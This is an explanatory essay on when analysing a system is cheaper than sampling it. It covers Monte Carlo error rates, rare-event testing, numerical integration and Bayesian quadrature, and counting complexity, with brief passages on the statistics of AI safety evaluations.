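# When reasoning about a system is cheaper than testing it, and how that changes as the system grows

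## How the cost of testing and the cost of reasoning are counted

One general way to find out how a system behaves is to run it on many inputs and record what happens. Another is to work out the behaviour from a description of the system, such as a set of equations, a program's source code or the weights of a neural network. Engineers, statisticians and computer scientists use both, often on the same object, and choose between them largely by how much work each takes. Both take more work as systems grow, but at different rates, so the method that takes less work for a small system may be impractical for a large one.

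Sampling, or testing, means running a system on randomly drawn inputs and estimating some quantity from the results. The simplest form is the Monte Carlo method, which draws inputs independently, runs the system on each and averages the results. Analysis, or reasoning, means deriving the quantity, or a guarantee about it, from the system's code, equations or weights. It therefore requires white-box access, whereas sampling needs only the system's inputs and outputs, which is called black-box access.

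Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, so at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. Any practical test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that to show convincingly that such a mechanism is correct, one has to take its structure into account rather than treat it as a black box.

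### The price of an average

Suppose the quantity wanted is an average, such as a mean output or the share of inputs on which a system fails (an average of ones and zeros). Let s² be the variance of the output over random inputs, that is, its average squared distance from the mean. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of N runs has variance N·s². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N², which leaves s²/N. This is the mean squared error of the Monte Carlo estimate. If e is the typical error one will accept, setting s²/N equal to e² gives

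N = s²/e².

Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and one more decimal digit takes a hundred times as many. The number of input dimensions does not appear in the formula. In *Rare Event Simulation*, a survey of methods for estimating failures of systems such as bridges and aircraft, Beck and Zuev (2015) say the main strength of Monte Carlo is that its accuracy does not depend on the dimension of the input or on the shape of the region where failures lie, even if that shape is a fractal.

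The cost of one run, T, does grow with the system, and the total cost is T·s²/e². In structural engineering, a single run may already be a heavy computation. T also includes the cost of judging the output. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that deciding whether an answer is correct often makes a test much slower than normal operation.

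A better estimator cannot remove the 1/ε² factor from the number of samples needed for a relative error of ε. Huber (2017), in *An optimal (ε,δ)-approximation scheme for the mean of random variables*, considers outputs whose standard deviation is at most c times their mean. Estimating the mean to within a relative error ε, except with probability δ, takes at least about 2c²ε⁻² ln(1/δ) samples, and Huber gives an estimator that needs only about that many. With c = 1, an error of 1% and a 5% chance of exceeding it, that is about 60,000 samples.

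### Rare events

For an event that happens with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is almost p when p is small. A relative error d is then a more useful target than an absolute one, because an estimate of "zero, give or take 0.001" fits one in a million and one in a billion equally well. Setting e = p·d turns the formula into N ≈ 1/(p·d²), so rarer events take more runs to measure.

Often a tester needs only some confidence that the failure rate is below p, not a measurement of the rate. If the rate were p, the chance of n runs without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For this chance to be at most 5%, n must be at least about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

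| Failure rate p | Runs to estimate p to within 10% | Failure-free runs for 95% confidence that the rate is below p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.000001 | about 100 million | about 3 million |

The 10% in the middle column is one standard error. Getting within that margin with 95% probability takes nearly four times as many runs. In an extreme case from wireless systems, *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* (2025) gives 1.54 × 10¹² as the number of samples needed to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 5%.

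Under the rule of three, which is familiar in medicine, an operation that has caused no complications in n patients may still have a complication risk as high as 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reading about such operations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful response to 520 hostile prompts, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true harm rate of one in a thousand prompts would pass this test 59% of the time.

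These figures assume that the test runs are independent and drawn from the conditions the system will meet in use. Test writers often produce families of near-identical prompts, which are not independent. By Kaur's correction, 520 prompts in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1, give only as much information as about 270 independent prompts. The assumption that test conditions match those in use matters more. If they differ, a clean result places no upper limit on the failure rate in use, unless some further argument connects the two. Cheap computing doesn't resolve every doubt about testing either. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back over twenty years of software assurance, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that much longer tests had become feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the "oracle" that marks answers right or wrong then became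 more important.

A sampler with some white-box knowledge can do better than these formulas. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures more likely, then weights each result to correct for this bias. The best such schemes keep the number of runs bounded however rare the event becomes. Beck and Zuev show that a single sample from the ideal distribution would give p exactly, but one must already know p to write that distribution down.

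### The price of an analysis

The crudest analysis checks every case. A system with n input bits has 2ⁿ cases, so each additional bit doubles the work, and a hundred bits give about 10³⁰ cases. An analysis is practical only if the system has structure, meaning some regularity that lets the analyst skip most of the cases.

How much work this saves depends on the regularity. If an output is the sum of n terms, each depending on one bit, its average is the sum of the n terms' averages, so the work grows in proportion to n instead of 2ⁿ. Sometimes the work doesn't depend on size at all. Dijkstra proves by induction that a simple search loop finds the first item with a required property. He shows that if the loop has worked correctly after any number of rounds, it will have worked correctly after one more, so the proof is the same length whether the loop runs ten times or ten million.

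Let A(n, e) be the cost of an analysis that reaches error e on a system of size n, and write T(n) for the cost of one run. Analysis is the cheaper method when

A(n, e) < T(n) · s²/e².

For a rare event, the right-hand side becomes T(n)/(p·d²), or 3·T(n)/p if a bound is enough. The crossover is the size or accuracy at which the two sides are equal. Dividing both sides by T(n) measures the work in runs, so analysis takes less work than sampling when it takes less than the equivalent of s²/e² runs. If that equivalent number of runs rises for the analysis as the system grows, sampling will take less work beyond some size. If it stays level, growth alone does not change which method takes less work. A demand for more accuracy generally favours analysis, since each further digit multiplies the number of runs sampling needs by a hundred, though some analyses also take much more work as e shrinks.

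*Competing with sampling*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a circuit that has a hundred input bits and outputs 0 or 1. Only the first ten bits affect the output, which is 1 in 49% of cases. Telling 49% from 50% by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Someone who knows that the other ninety bits are idle can get the exact answer by trying all 1,024 settings of the first ten. The variance is about 0.25, so this takes less computation than sampling when 1,024 < 0.25/e², that is, when the acceptable error e is below about 1.6 percentage points. Sampling is better if a larger error is acceptable. If there is time for only 512 runs, ARC expects errors of the same order from both methods. The work of discovering that ninety bits are idle should also be counted in A, and may well be the larger part of it.

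### What can grow

A system can grow in several ways, which affect the inequality differently. Adding input dimensions multiplies the cases an exhaustive check must cover, but changes the sampling formula only through s² or T. If the system can be in more distinct states, an exact method must fill longer tables, while a simulation visits only the states on its path. In a plain neural network, where every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, the computation for one run grows with the square of the width (neurons per layer) and in proportion to the depth (number of layers). Greater depth also gives an approximate analysis more steps at which to accumulate error.

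The more components a program has, the more reliable each one must be. If each of N components is correct with probability p, Dijkstra estimates the probability that the whole program is correct as roughly pᴺ. A program with a thousand components, each 99% likely to be correct, is almost certainly wrong. For that program to have a 90% chance of being correct, each component can have only about a one in ten thousand chance of being faulty.

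More use also counts as growth, even if the system never changes. If each use independently has probability p of failing, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli consider flight software that reads ten inputs a second and must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission. That allows a failure rate of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Observing one failure at that rate would take about 10¹⁰ hours, which is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with ten thousand copies.

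Language models raise the same difficulty because they answer so many queries. The expected number of failures is the number of queries multiplied by the failure probability, which is how *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts test results into expected incidents. To expect fewer than one failure in Q queries, the failure rate must be below 1/Q. By the rule of three, establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 3Q test runs without a failure, three times as many as the queries the test is meant to cover. This is hardly practical for a service that answers billions of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls test sets of that size intractable and extrapolates from smaller tests instead.

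### Guarantees, estimates and proofs

The amount of computation a method needs means little unless we also know what the method guarantees. A worst-case guarantee covers every system in a class. An average-case guarantee covers a typical system drawn from the class, such as a neural network with random weights, but allows large errors on unusual members. Monte Carlo has a worst-case guarantee in this sense, because its error formula, s²/N, holds for every system with finite variance, and only the choice of inputs is random. An analysis that relies on a regularity of typical systems can need less computation but still fail badly on a system that someone has designed or trained to be atypical.

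A proof can also establish that something never happens, whereas an estimate only gives how often it happens. Clean test runs can't rule something out unless they cover every possible run, which is why Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. Littlewood and Strigini similarly distinguish evidence that a program is perfect from evidence that its failure rate is below some figure. They also complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Even if a proof takes a thousand times as much work as a sampled estimate, sampling is not necessarily the better method, because the person checking the system may need a proof.

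Analysis can yield an estimate without a proof, and such an estimate differs in kind from one obtained by sampling. ARC imagines a function of n bits that outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, on the assumption that the hundred inputs are representative. If the function's structure gave no reason to expect an average other than 0, a purely deductive estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because it would count the hundred known outputs and infer nothing from them about the others.

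### An alarm with three conditions

In an example from ARC, an alarm sounds only if three independent conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. The alarm's probability is therefore 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing it sound once by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, or some 32,000 years at a million runs a second. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs, or three seconds. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour in AI models this way.

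Each condition will occur about once in a million runs, which is enough to estimate only the order of magnitude of its probability. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes 100 million runs for each condition, and the product of the estimates then has a relative error of about 17%. Direct sampling to the same accuracy would take more than 3 × 10¹⁹ runs.

The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli examine a system similar to the alarm, in which three separately written versions of a program vote on each output and the system fails when at least two are wrong together. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in 10¹² executions. Without independence that calculation is meaningless, and testing whether joint failures are rare enough requires the enormous test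 that the calculation was supposed to avoid. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The same objection applies to the alarm. If the second and third conditions accompany the first on just one occasion in a thousand, the alarm's true probability is 10⁻⁹, a billion times the calculated figure. In a million runs the first condition would occur about once, far too rarely to reveal the link. The whole reduction in testing therefore depends on the conditions being independent, which has to be established from the alarm's construction because the three million runs cannot show it.

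## Numerical integration: formulas win in few dimensions, random points in many

The integral of a function f over the unit cube, where each of d variables runs from 0 to 1, is the average of f over uniformly random inputs. Numerical integration is therefore a pure case of estimating a system's average output. The system is f, one run is one evaluation of f at a point, and the system's size is the dimension d. For several classes of functions, mathematicians also know the minimum number of evaluations any method needs.

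The alternative to random points is a quadrature rule, a formula that evaluates f at chosen points and adds up the values with chosen weights. Like Monte Carlo, it uses only values of f, but its user also knows something from f's definition, usually that f is smooth, and can deduce roughly how f behaves between the points. That deduction is the analysis in this case, and its reliability depends on what the user knows about f.

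### Grids and the d = 2r crossover

In one dimension, the midpoint rule divides the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal pieces and averages the values of f at their midpoints. *Optimal Algorithms for Numerical Integration* (Novak, 2023) gives its worst-case errors. If the slope of f stays between −1 and 1, the error is at most 1/(4N), and no other rule with N points guarantees a smaller one. If the second derivative stays between −1 and 1, the error is at most 1/(24N²), so seven points are enough for an error of 0.001. The function ½(x − ½)² is a worst case for the rule under this second condition. Its variance is 1/720, so Monte Carlo needs about 1,400 points for a typical error of 0.001.

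A grid in d dimensions with m points along each side has N = mᵈ points, spaced about N^(−1/d) apart. If all partial derivatives of f up to order r lie between −1 and 1, a suitable rule integrates the first terms of f's Taylor series around each grid point exactly, leaving an error of about the spacing raised to the power r. The worst-case error is therefore about N^(−r/d), compared with N^(−1/2) for Monte Carlo in any dimension. The crossover is at d = 2r, where the two rates are equal.

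The table gives the number of points needed for an error of 0.001 when r = 2, with all constants set to one. The last column is for a method that combines the two approaches.

| Dimension d | Grid | Monte Carlo | Grid and random points combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 million | 16 |
| 4 | 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 20 | 10³⁰ | 1 million | 100,000 |

In twenty dimensions, halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many points with the grid, but only four times as many with Monte Carlo. Needing more accuracy favours most kinds of analysis, but here it favours sampling once d exceeds 2r.

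### Bakhvalov's lower bound

In 1959 the Russian mathematician Nikolai Bakhvalov proved that no deterministic method can improve on the rate N^(−r/d) for these functions, however it places the points. *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration* (Novak, 2014) sketches the proof, which takes any proposed method and constructs a function on which it does no better than this rate.

If the cube is divided into 2N small cells, f can have one smooth bump in each. A cell is about N^(−1/d) wide, so the limit on the derivatives keeps a bump's height to about N^(−r/d). The cell's volume is about 1/N, so the integral of one bump is about N^(−r/d)/N. A method that evaluates f at N points misses at least N of the bumps. Turning N of the missed bumps upside down changes the integral by about 2N^(−r/d) but not the values the method has used, so its answer stays the same. Its error is therefore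 at least about N^(−r/d) for one of the two functions. This holds even if the method chooses each point based on earlier values, because those values are the same for both functions.

Bakhvalov's constants depend on the dimension d, so his result alone does not show how the number of points needed for a fixed error grows with d. The 2016 paper *Product rules are optimal for numerical integration in classical smoothness spaces* gives matching upper and lower bounds. Novak states the number of points needed for error e as roughly (c·d/e)^(d/r), where c depends only on r. Mathematicians call such exponential growth in d the curse of dimensionality.

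In 1971, Maung Zho Newn and Sharygin found the exact optimal error for one class of functions. If f never changes by more than the largest change in any one coordinate, the best error that N points can guarantee is d/(2d + 2) · N^(−1/d), whenever N is the number of points in a regular grid. In twenty dimensions, a grid with five points per side has 5²⁰ points, about 95 trillion, and guarantees an error of at most 0.095. But such a function varies by at most 1 over the cube, so its variance is at most 1/4, and 28 random points give a typical error of at most about 0.095.

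The 28 random points come with a weaker guarantee than the grid, whose error limit is certain to hold for every function in the class. An unlucky draw of random points can give a larger error. But the bump argument doesn't apply to random points, because whoever builds the function has to fix it before knowing where the points will fall.

Deterministic rules can need exponentially many points as the number of variables grows, even for very smooth functions. Novak describes functions of d variables that have derivatives of every order, built from products of 1, cos 2πx and sin 2πx with one factor for each variable. With a suitable limit on the functions' size, every deterministic rule with N points has a squared worst-case error of at least 1 − N/2ᵈ. In a hundred dimensions, an error of 0.1 therefore requires more than 10³⁰ points. The average square of these functions is at most 1, so a hundred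 random points typically give an error of 0.1 or less.

### Using smoothness and randomness together

Bakhvalov also found that the best rate for methods that may use randomness is N^(−r/d − 1/2), the product of the two rates above. Novak describes a method that reaches this rate. It uses half the points to build an approximation g to f, called a control variate in statistics, that can be integrated exactly. It then estimates the average of the remainder, f − g, with random points and adds it to the integral of g. The typical size of the remainder is about N^(−r/d), so the standard deviation s in the Monte Carlo formula shrinks by that factor, and the error becomes about N^(−r/d) · N^(−1/2).

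In any fixed dimension, this combination eventually needs fewer points than either method alone. The analysis removes the part of the function that smoothness makes predictable, and sampling estimates the rest. The predictable part shrinks as the dimension rises. For r = 2 and d = 100, the combined method still needs about 590,000 points for an error of 0.001, which is little better than the million that Monte Carlo needs.

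The constants may remove even that advantage. Novak's upper bound on the combined method's error includes a factor of d^((r+1)/2), which is about 89 when r = 2 and d = 20. If the true factor were that large, the 100,000 points in the table would become about 180 million, and plain Monte Carlo would be better. In 2023 Novak listed the true power of d as an open problem. He also warns that a randomised method he devised with David Krieg, which has the best possible rates, is hard to implement in higher dimensions and has large errors at moderate N.

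### Quasi-Monte Carlo and the mortgage problem

A stronger smoothness assumption removes the dimension from the exponent of N. Suppose f has mixed derivatives of up to order r in every variable at once, and these are bounded in a suitable average sense. According to Novak, the best deterministic rate is then N^(−r) · (log N)^((d−1)/2). The logarithmic factor can still be large when d is large. With r = 2, d = 20, a million points and constants set to one, the formula gives an error of about 0.07, while Monte Carlo's is 0.001.

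Quasi-Monte Carlo methods have similar error bounds. They take a plain average, as Monte Carlo does, but over a fixed sequence of points designed to fill the cube evenly, such as a Sobol or Halton sequence. Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen, in *Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension*, give an error bound of order (log N)ᵈ/N. In a few dimensions this is far better than Monte Carlo's N^(−1/2). In 360 dimensions with a million points, the factor (log N)ᵈ is about 10⁴¹⁰, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

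In the mid-1990s, Paskov and Traub priced a security backed by a pool of mortgages in *Faster Valuation of Financial Derivatives*. The mortgages had thirty years of monthly payments, with one uncertain quantity per month, so pricing the security required ten integrals in up to 360 dimensions. They compared quasi-Monte Carlo, using Sobol and Halton points, with plain Monte Carlo and with a version that pairs each random point with its mirror image to reduce the variance. According to Columbia University's *real world financial computation*, quasi-Monte Carlo beat random sampling, contrary to the conventional wisdom on Wall Street.

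Caflisch and colleagues attribute such results to a low effective dimension. The effective dimension is roughly the number of variables that account for nearly all of the variance, and describing the same problem differently can often lower it. Suppose the integrand depends on a random path of interest rates. If the path is built month by month, all 360 random numbers matter to a similar degree. A Brownian bridge uses the first random number to fix the end of the path, the second to fix the middle, and the next ones to fix the middles of the two halves. The integral is the same, but the first few numbers now determine most of the path's shape, and quasi-Monte Carlo points are most evenly spaced in their first few coordinates.

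In 1998, Ian Sloan and Henryk Woźniakowski developed a theory in which each variable has a weight that limits how strongly f can depend on it. If the sum of the weights stays bounded as variables are added, the number of points needed for a given error has an upper limit that does not depend on d. Weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on never total more than 1.65, whereas the total of equal weights grows with d. ARC's circuit with ninety idle inputs out of a hundred is an extreme case of the same structure. A problem's nominal dimension can therefore be a misleading guide to whether formulas or random points will work better.

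### Bayesian quadrature

In 1987 the statistician Anthony O'Hagan objected that Monte Carlo doesn't use the positions of its points. If two of three random points land in the same place, the second provides no new information about f, yet the plain average counts that value twice. A method that used the positions could weight the values accordingly.

Bayesian quadrature treats the integral as an unknown quantity to infer from data. It is part of probabilistic numerics, which treats numerical calculations in general as statistical inference. Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026) say in *Bayesian Quadrature* that O'Hagan and Persi Diaconis popularised the method in the late 1980s.

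The method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the functions f might be. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, under which the values of f at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. The user specifies its mean, often zero, and its kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A user who expects f to vary slowly chooses a kernel that decreases slowly with distance. The kernel's form also determines how many derivatives f is assumed to have.

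The user then evaluates f at N points and conditions on the results, which leaves only functions that pass through the observed values. Each remaining function has an integral. Because integration is a linear operation, these integrals also follow a normal distribution. Its mean is the estimate and its variance measures the remaining uncertainty:

estimate = w·f, variance = v − w·z, where w = K⁻¹z.

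Here f is the list of observed values, and K is their N × N covariance matrix. The list z holds each value's covariance with the integral, and v is the integral's variance before any evaluations.

For example, the kernel min(x, x′) on the interval from 0 to 1 describes Brownian motion, a jagged random path that starts at zero. With evaluations at ½ and 1, z is (3/8, 1/2) and v is 1/3. The weights are then ½ and ¼, and the variance is 1/48, so the standard deviation is about 0.14. For f(x) = x², the estimate is 0.375 and the true integral is 0.333. These are the weights of the trapezoidal rule, which joins the observed values with straight lines, and Mahsereci and Karvonen note that this kernel reproduces that rule in general. If the two points were almost in the same place, their values would be almost perfectly correlated and would in effect count as one observation, as O'Hagan wanted.

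The Bayesian weights also make sense to someone who rejects the prior, because for a given set of points they minimise the largest possible error over a class of functions associated with the kernel. The posterior variance is the square of that error, and this link lets mathematicians prove how fast the method converges. François-Xavier Briol and his co-authors proved convergence rates for one version in *Frank-Wolfe Bayesian Quadrature* (2015), responding to doubts about whether the method's error bars were sensible by non-Bayesian standards. *BayesSum* (2025), which extends the method to discrete spaces, cites later work by Briol's group as part of the theoretical and experimental evidence that Bayesian quadrature needs far fewer evaluations than Monte Carlo for the same error.

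How many fewer depends on the dimension. For the widely used Matérn kernels, which have an adjustable smoothness, Mahsereci and Karvonen give an error of order N^(−b/d) if f has b derivatives in a suitable sense, the kernel assumes at least that many, and the points are evenly spread. No deterministic rule has a better rate for such functions, so the curse of dimensionality applies to Bayesian quadrature as well. The theorem also requires b to be greater than d/2, which is the same as requiring d to be below the d = 2r crossover, with b in place of r. The rate therefore always beats N^(−1/2) where the theorem applies, but in twenty dimensions the theorem applies only if f has more than ten derivatives.

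### The cost of the weights

Finding the weights means solving N equations in N unknowns, which generally takes on the order of N³ operations. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many operations each evaluation of f takes. If f has as many derivatives as dimensions, the error is about 1/N, so an accuracy of 0.001 takes 1,000 points instead of Monte Carlo's million. Finding the weights for 1,000 points takes about a billion operations, so the method reduces total computation if each evaluation takes more than about 1,000 operations. An engineering simulation easily exceeds that, but a short formula does not. With a million points, finding the weights would take 10¹⁸ operations and K would have 10¹² entries.

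The list z is a further obstacle because its entries are themselves integrals. Exact formulas for them exist only for certain pairs of kernel and input distribution, mostly with uniform or normal inputs. Mahsereci and Karvonen say that a typical application therefore has a low-dimensional integrand and few evaluations. They judge the method "not a serious competitor" to Monte Carlo and quasi-Monte Carlo at present in high dimensions or when a problem needs many evaluations, apart from some special cases. Faster versions exist, but they depend on particular kernels or arrangements of points. *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (2015) had already raised the question of how far the extra computation could be reduced.

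### When the prior is wrong

One objection is that f may look nothing like a draw from the prior. Mahsereci and Karvonen accept that some mismatch is inevitable outside toy examples, and how much harm it does depends on the kind of mismatch.

With a Matérn kernel, a wrong guess about the smoothness of f does little harm. Overestimating how many derivatives f has still gives the best convergence rate for its actual smoothness, provided that the points are evenly spread. Underestimating the number gives only the rate for the assumed smoothness. With the squared-exponential kernel, another common choice, convergence is extremely fast for a class of functions so small that it contains no polynomial except zero, but current theory gives no guarantee outside that class.

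In Bayesian quadrature, the error bar is easier to get wrong than the estimate. Monte Carlo measures its uncertainty from the scatter of the outputs, but in Bayesian quadrature with a fixed kernel, the variance depends on where the points are and not on the function's values there. In the example above, the variance would still be 1/48 for f(x) = 100x², although the error would be about 4.2, or 29 standard deviations. Users therefore fit the kernel's scale and other settings to the observed values, but this can also mislead when there are few of them.

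Ordinary quadrature rules are open to the same objection, because they also rely on assumptions about f. Mahsereci and Karvonen illustrate this with two functions on the interval from 0 to 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which assumes that f resembles a polynomial, integrates eˣ to machine precision almost at once. It has no such advantage on a function with a kink at ½. A Bayesian prior makes the assumption explicit, so a user can question and change it.

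*Hierarchical Bayesian Quadrature* (Weiland, Karvonen and Hennig, 2026) addresses functions that vary quickly in some regions and slowly in others, which a single standard kernel fits badly. In one example, from an epidemic model with unknown infection and recovery rates, the integrand is nearly flat except along a narrow curved ridge, and each evaluation requires solving a system of differential equations. The method splits the domain into boxes, fits a separate kernel in each, and adds points where the uncertainty is greatest. It splits a box only if the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty for the extra settings. With 150 evaluations, it concentrates its points on the ridge, whereas standard Bayesian quadrature spreads them evenly. It does substantially better than the standard method on such functions, and about as well on functions that vary at a similar rate throughout. But to give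 a reliable fit in d dimensions, every box must contain at least 5ᵈ points, which is 25 in two dimensions and almost 10 million in ten.

### Attempts to make it scale

Other recent work reduces the N³ number of operations itself. *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (Zhu and Li, 2026) replaces the kernel with a sum of m fixed functions, such as sines or polynomials, whose integrals are easy to compute. The calculation then takes about N·m² + m³ operations, and the error falls as fast as with the full kernel. In tests with 1,024 points in two dimensions, this method took roughly 1–3% of the full method's running time and had a smaller typical error in every setting.

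How much computation this saves on large problems depends on how small m can be. If the evaluations are exact, the points are evenly spread and f is no smoother than the kernel assumes, m has to grow in proportion to N, and the computation is again cubic in N, though with a smaller constant. If the evaluations contain random noise, far fewer functions are enough for a sufficiently smooth f, but the error falls only as N^(−1/2), the same rate as Monte Carlo. For exact evaluations, the error bounds still have d in the exponent and require more than d/2 derivatives. Zhu and Li's method therefore reduces the computation per point but not the number of points that a high-dimensional integral needs.

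## Counting and volume: what complexity theory says about doing without randomness

Counting is another form of averaging. Suppose a program reads n bits and outputs 1 if they form a solution and 0 otherwise. Its average output over all 2ⁿ inputs is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so computing the average exactly is the same task as counting the solutions. Complexity theorists study how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its input. They usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

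### Exact counting and the permanent

The standard example of a hard counting problem is computing the permanent of an n × n matrix. There are n! ways to choose one entry from each row with no two in the same column. Multiplying the entries in each choice and adding up the n! products gives the permanent. Suppose the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 if that worker can do that job and 0 if not. Each way of giving every worker a different job they can do adds 1 to the sum, so the permanent counts these assignments, which graph theorists call perfect matchings.

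The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products, which makes it far easier to compute. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant, and a series of such subtractions reduces the matrix to one whose determinant is a single product. For n = 100 this takes about 330,000 multiplications. The same subtractions do change the permanent, and the best known exact methods for computing it take about 2ⁿ steps (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*), or about 10³⁰ for n = 100.

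In 1979 Leslie Valiant defined #P ("sharp P") as the class of counting problems in which a computer can check any one proposed solution in polynomial time. He proved that the permanent is #P-complete, even if every entry is 0 or 1. This means that it is in #P and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in #P. One such problem is counting the inputs on which a given fast program outputs 1, so an efficient exact method for the permanent would also give the exact average output of any such program. Counting can be this hard even when finding a solution is easy. For example, a computer can find one perfect matching in polynomial time.

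Nobody has proved that #P-complete problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. A proof that P ≠ NP would be enough, because counting solutions also reveals whether there are any. That question was still open in December 2026, according to the theorist Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that computing the permanent takes more than polynomially many operations if an algorithm may only add and multiply. If the constants in the bound are set to one, the proven minimum for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix is only about 3 million operations. Fortnow cautions in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that ordinary programs may be much more powerful than these restricted algorithms.

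Exact counting has also turned out to be somewhat easier than theorists expected. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that exactly counts the solutions of formulas made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of k conditions on single variables to hold. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that for n variables it takes time roughly 2 to the power n·(log log n)/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. The factor multiplying n falls very slowly, from 0.74 for a thousand variables to 0.63 for a trillion (using natural logarithms), so the running time is still far from polynomial.

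### Approximate counting

Many applications need only an approximate count, with a relative error of at most ε. If solutions make up a share p of all inputs, plain Monte Carlo needs about 1/(p·ε²) runs by the formula for rare events, and p may be as small as 2⁻ⁿ.

Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a way around this in 1983 for formulas in disjunctive form. Such a formula has m clauses, each requiring certain variables to have certain values, and is true if at least one clause is true. It could list the combinations of broken parts that would make a machine fail. Suppose 100 clauses each fix 50 variables. Each clause is true on one input in 2⁵⁰, so at most one input in about 10¹³ satisfies the formula, and plain sampling needs at least 10¹⁵ runs for a 10% error.

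Karp and Luby start with the number of solutions to each clause, which is easy to compute. A clause that fixes 50 of n variables has 2ⁿ⁻⁵⁰ solutions. Adding up these numbers overcounts, because an input that satisfies three clauses is counted three times. The algorithm therefore picks a clause at random, in proportion to its number of solutions, and then picks a random solution of that clause. It scores 1 if the input satisfies no earlier clause, and 0 otherwise. Each solution of the formula scores 1 only with the first clause it satisfies, so the average score multiplied by the overcounted total is the true count. The average score is at least 1/m, so m/ε² samples are enough, which is 10,000 in this example. This is importance sampling with white-box knowledge, because the algorithm uses the formula to find solutions and samples them to measure how much the clauses overlap.

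The permanent needs a more elaborate method. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda gave a randomised polynomial-time approximation for any matrix with no negative entries. For a 0–1 matrix, their algorithm walks at random among perfect matchings and near-perfect ones, which leave one worker and one job unpaired. Each step changes one or two pairs. Near-perfect matchings sometimes outnumber perfect ones exponentially, and an unweighted walk would then almost never reach a perfect one. The algorithm therefore weights near-perfect matchings according to which worker and job are left over, so that the walk spends a reasonable share of its time at perfect matchings. The correct weights are ratios of unknown counts, so the algorithm starts with a matrix of ones, where they are easy to calculate. It then gradually lowers the entries that should be zero, re-estimating the weights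 from the walk as it goes.

A later version by Ivona Bezáková and colleagues takes about n⁷ steps for a fixed accuracy, ignoring logarithms. If the constant factors are one, n⁷ is less than 2ⁿ once n exceeds 36, so exact calculation takes fewer steps for small matrices and random walks take fewer for large ones. The matrix version covers only pairings between two separate groups. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) lists a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for pairings within a single group among the results that OpenAI released in October 2026.

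### The volume of a convex body

A body is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The obvious way to estimate its volume is to put it in a box, draw random points in the box and count how many land in the body. The table shows how this works for a ball that just fits into a cube. A ball doesn't need sampling because its volume has an exact formula, but the example shows what happens with bodies that have no such formula.

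| Dimension | Ball's share of the cube | Random points for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 27 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 40,000 |
| 20 | 2.5 in 100 million | 4 billion |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 5 × 10⁷¹ |

The ball's share shrinks so fast that, for a fixed number of points, the relative error explodes.

In 1989 Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan found a randomised algorithm that approximates the volume in polynomial time. It needs only a small ball inside the body, a large ball containing it, and a membership oracle, a black box that returns "inside" or "outside" for any given point. In outline, the method builds a chain of nested bodies from the small ball to the full body, each with at most twice the volume of the one before. It then uses random points to estimate the share of each body that lies in the next smaller one. Every share is at least one half, so points that land in the smaller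 body are never rare. Dividing the small ball's volume by the product of the shares gives the volume of the full body.

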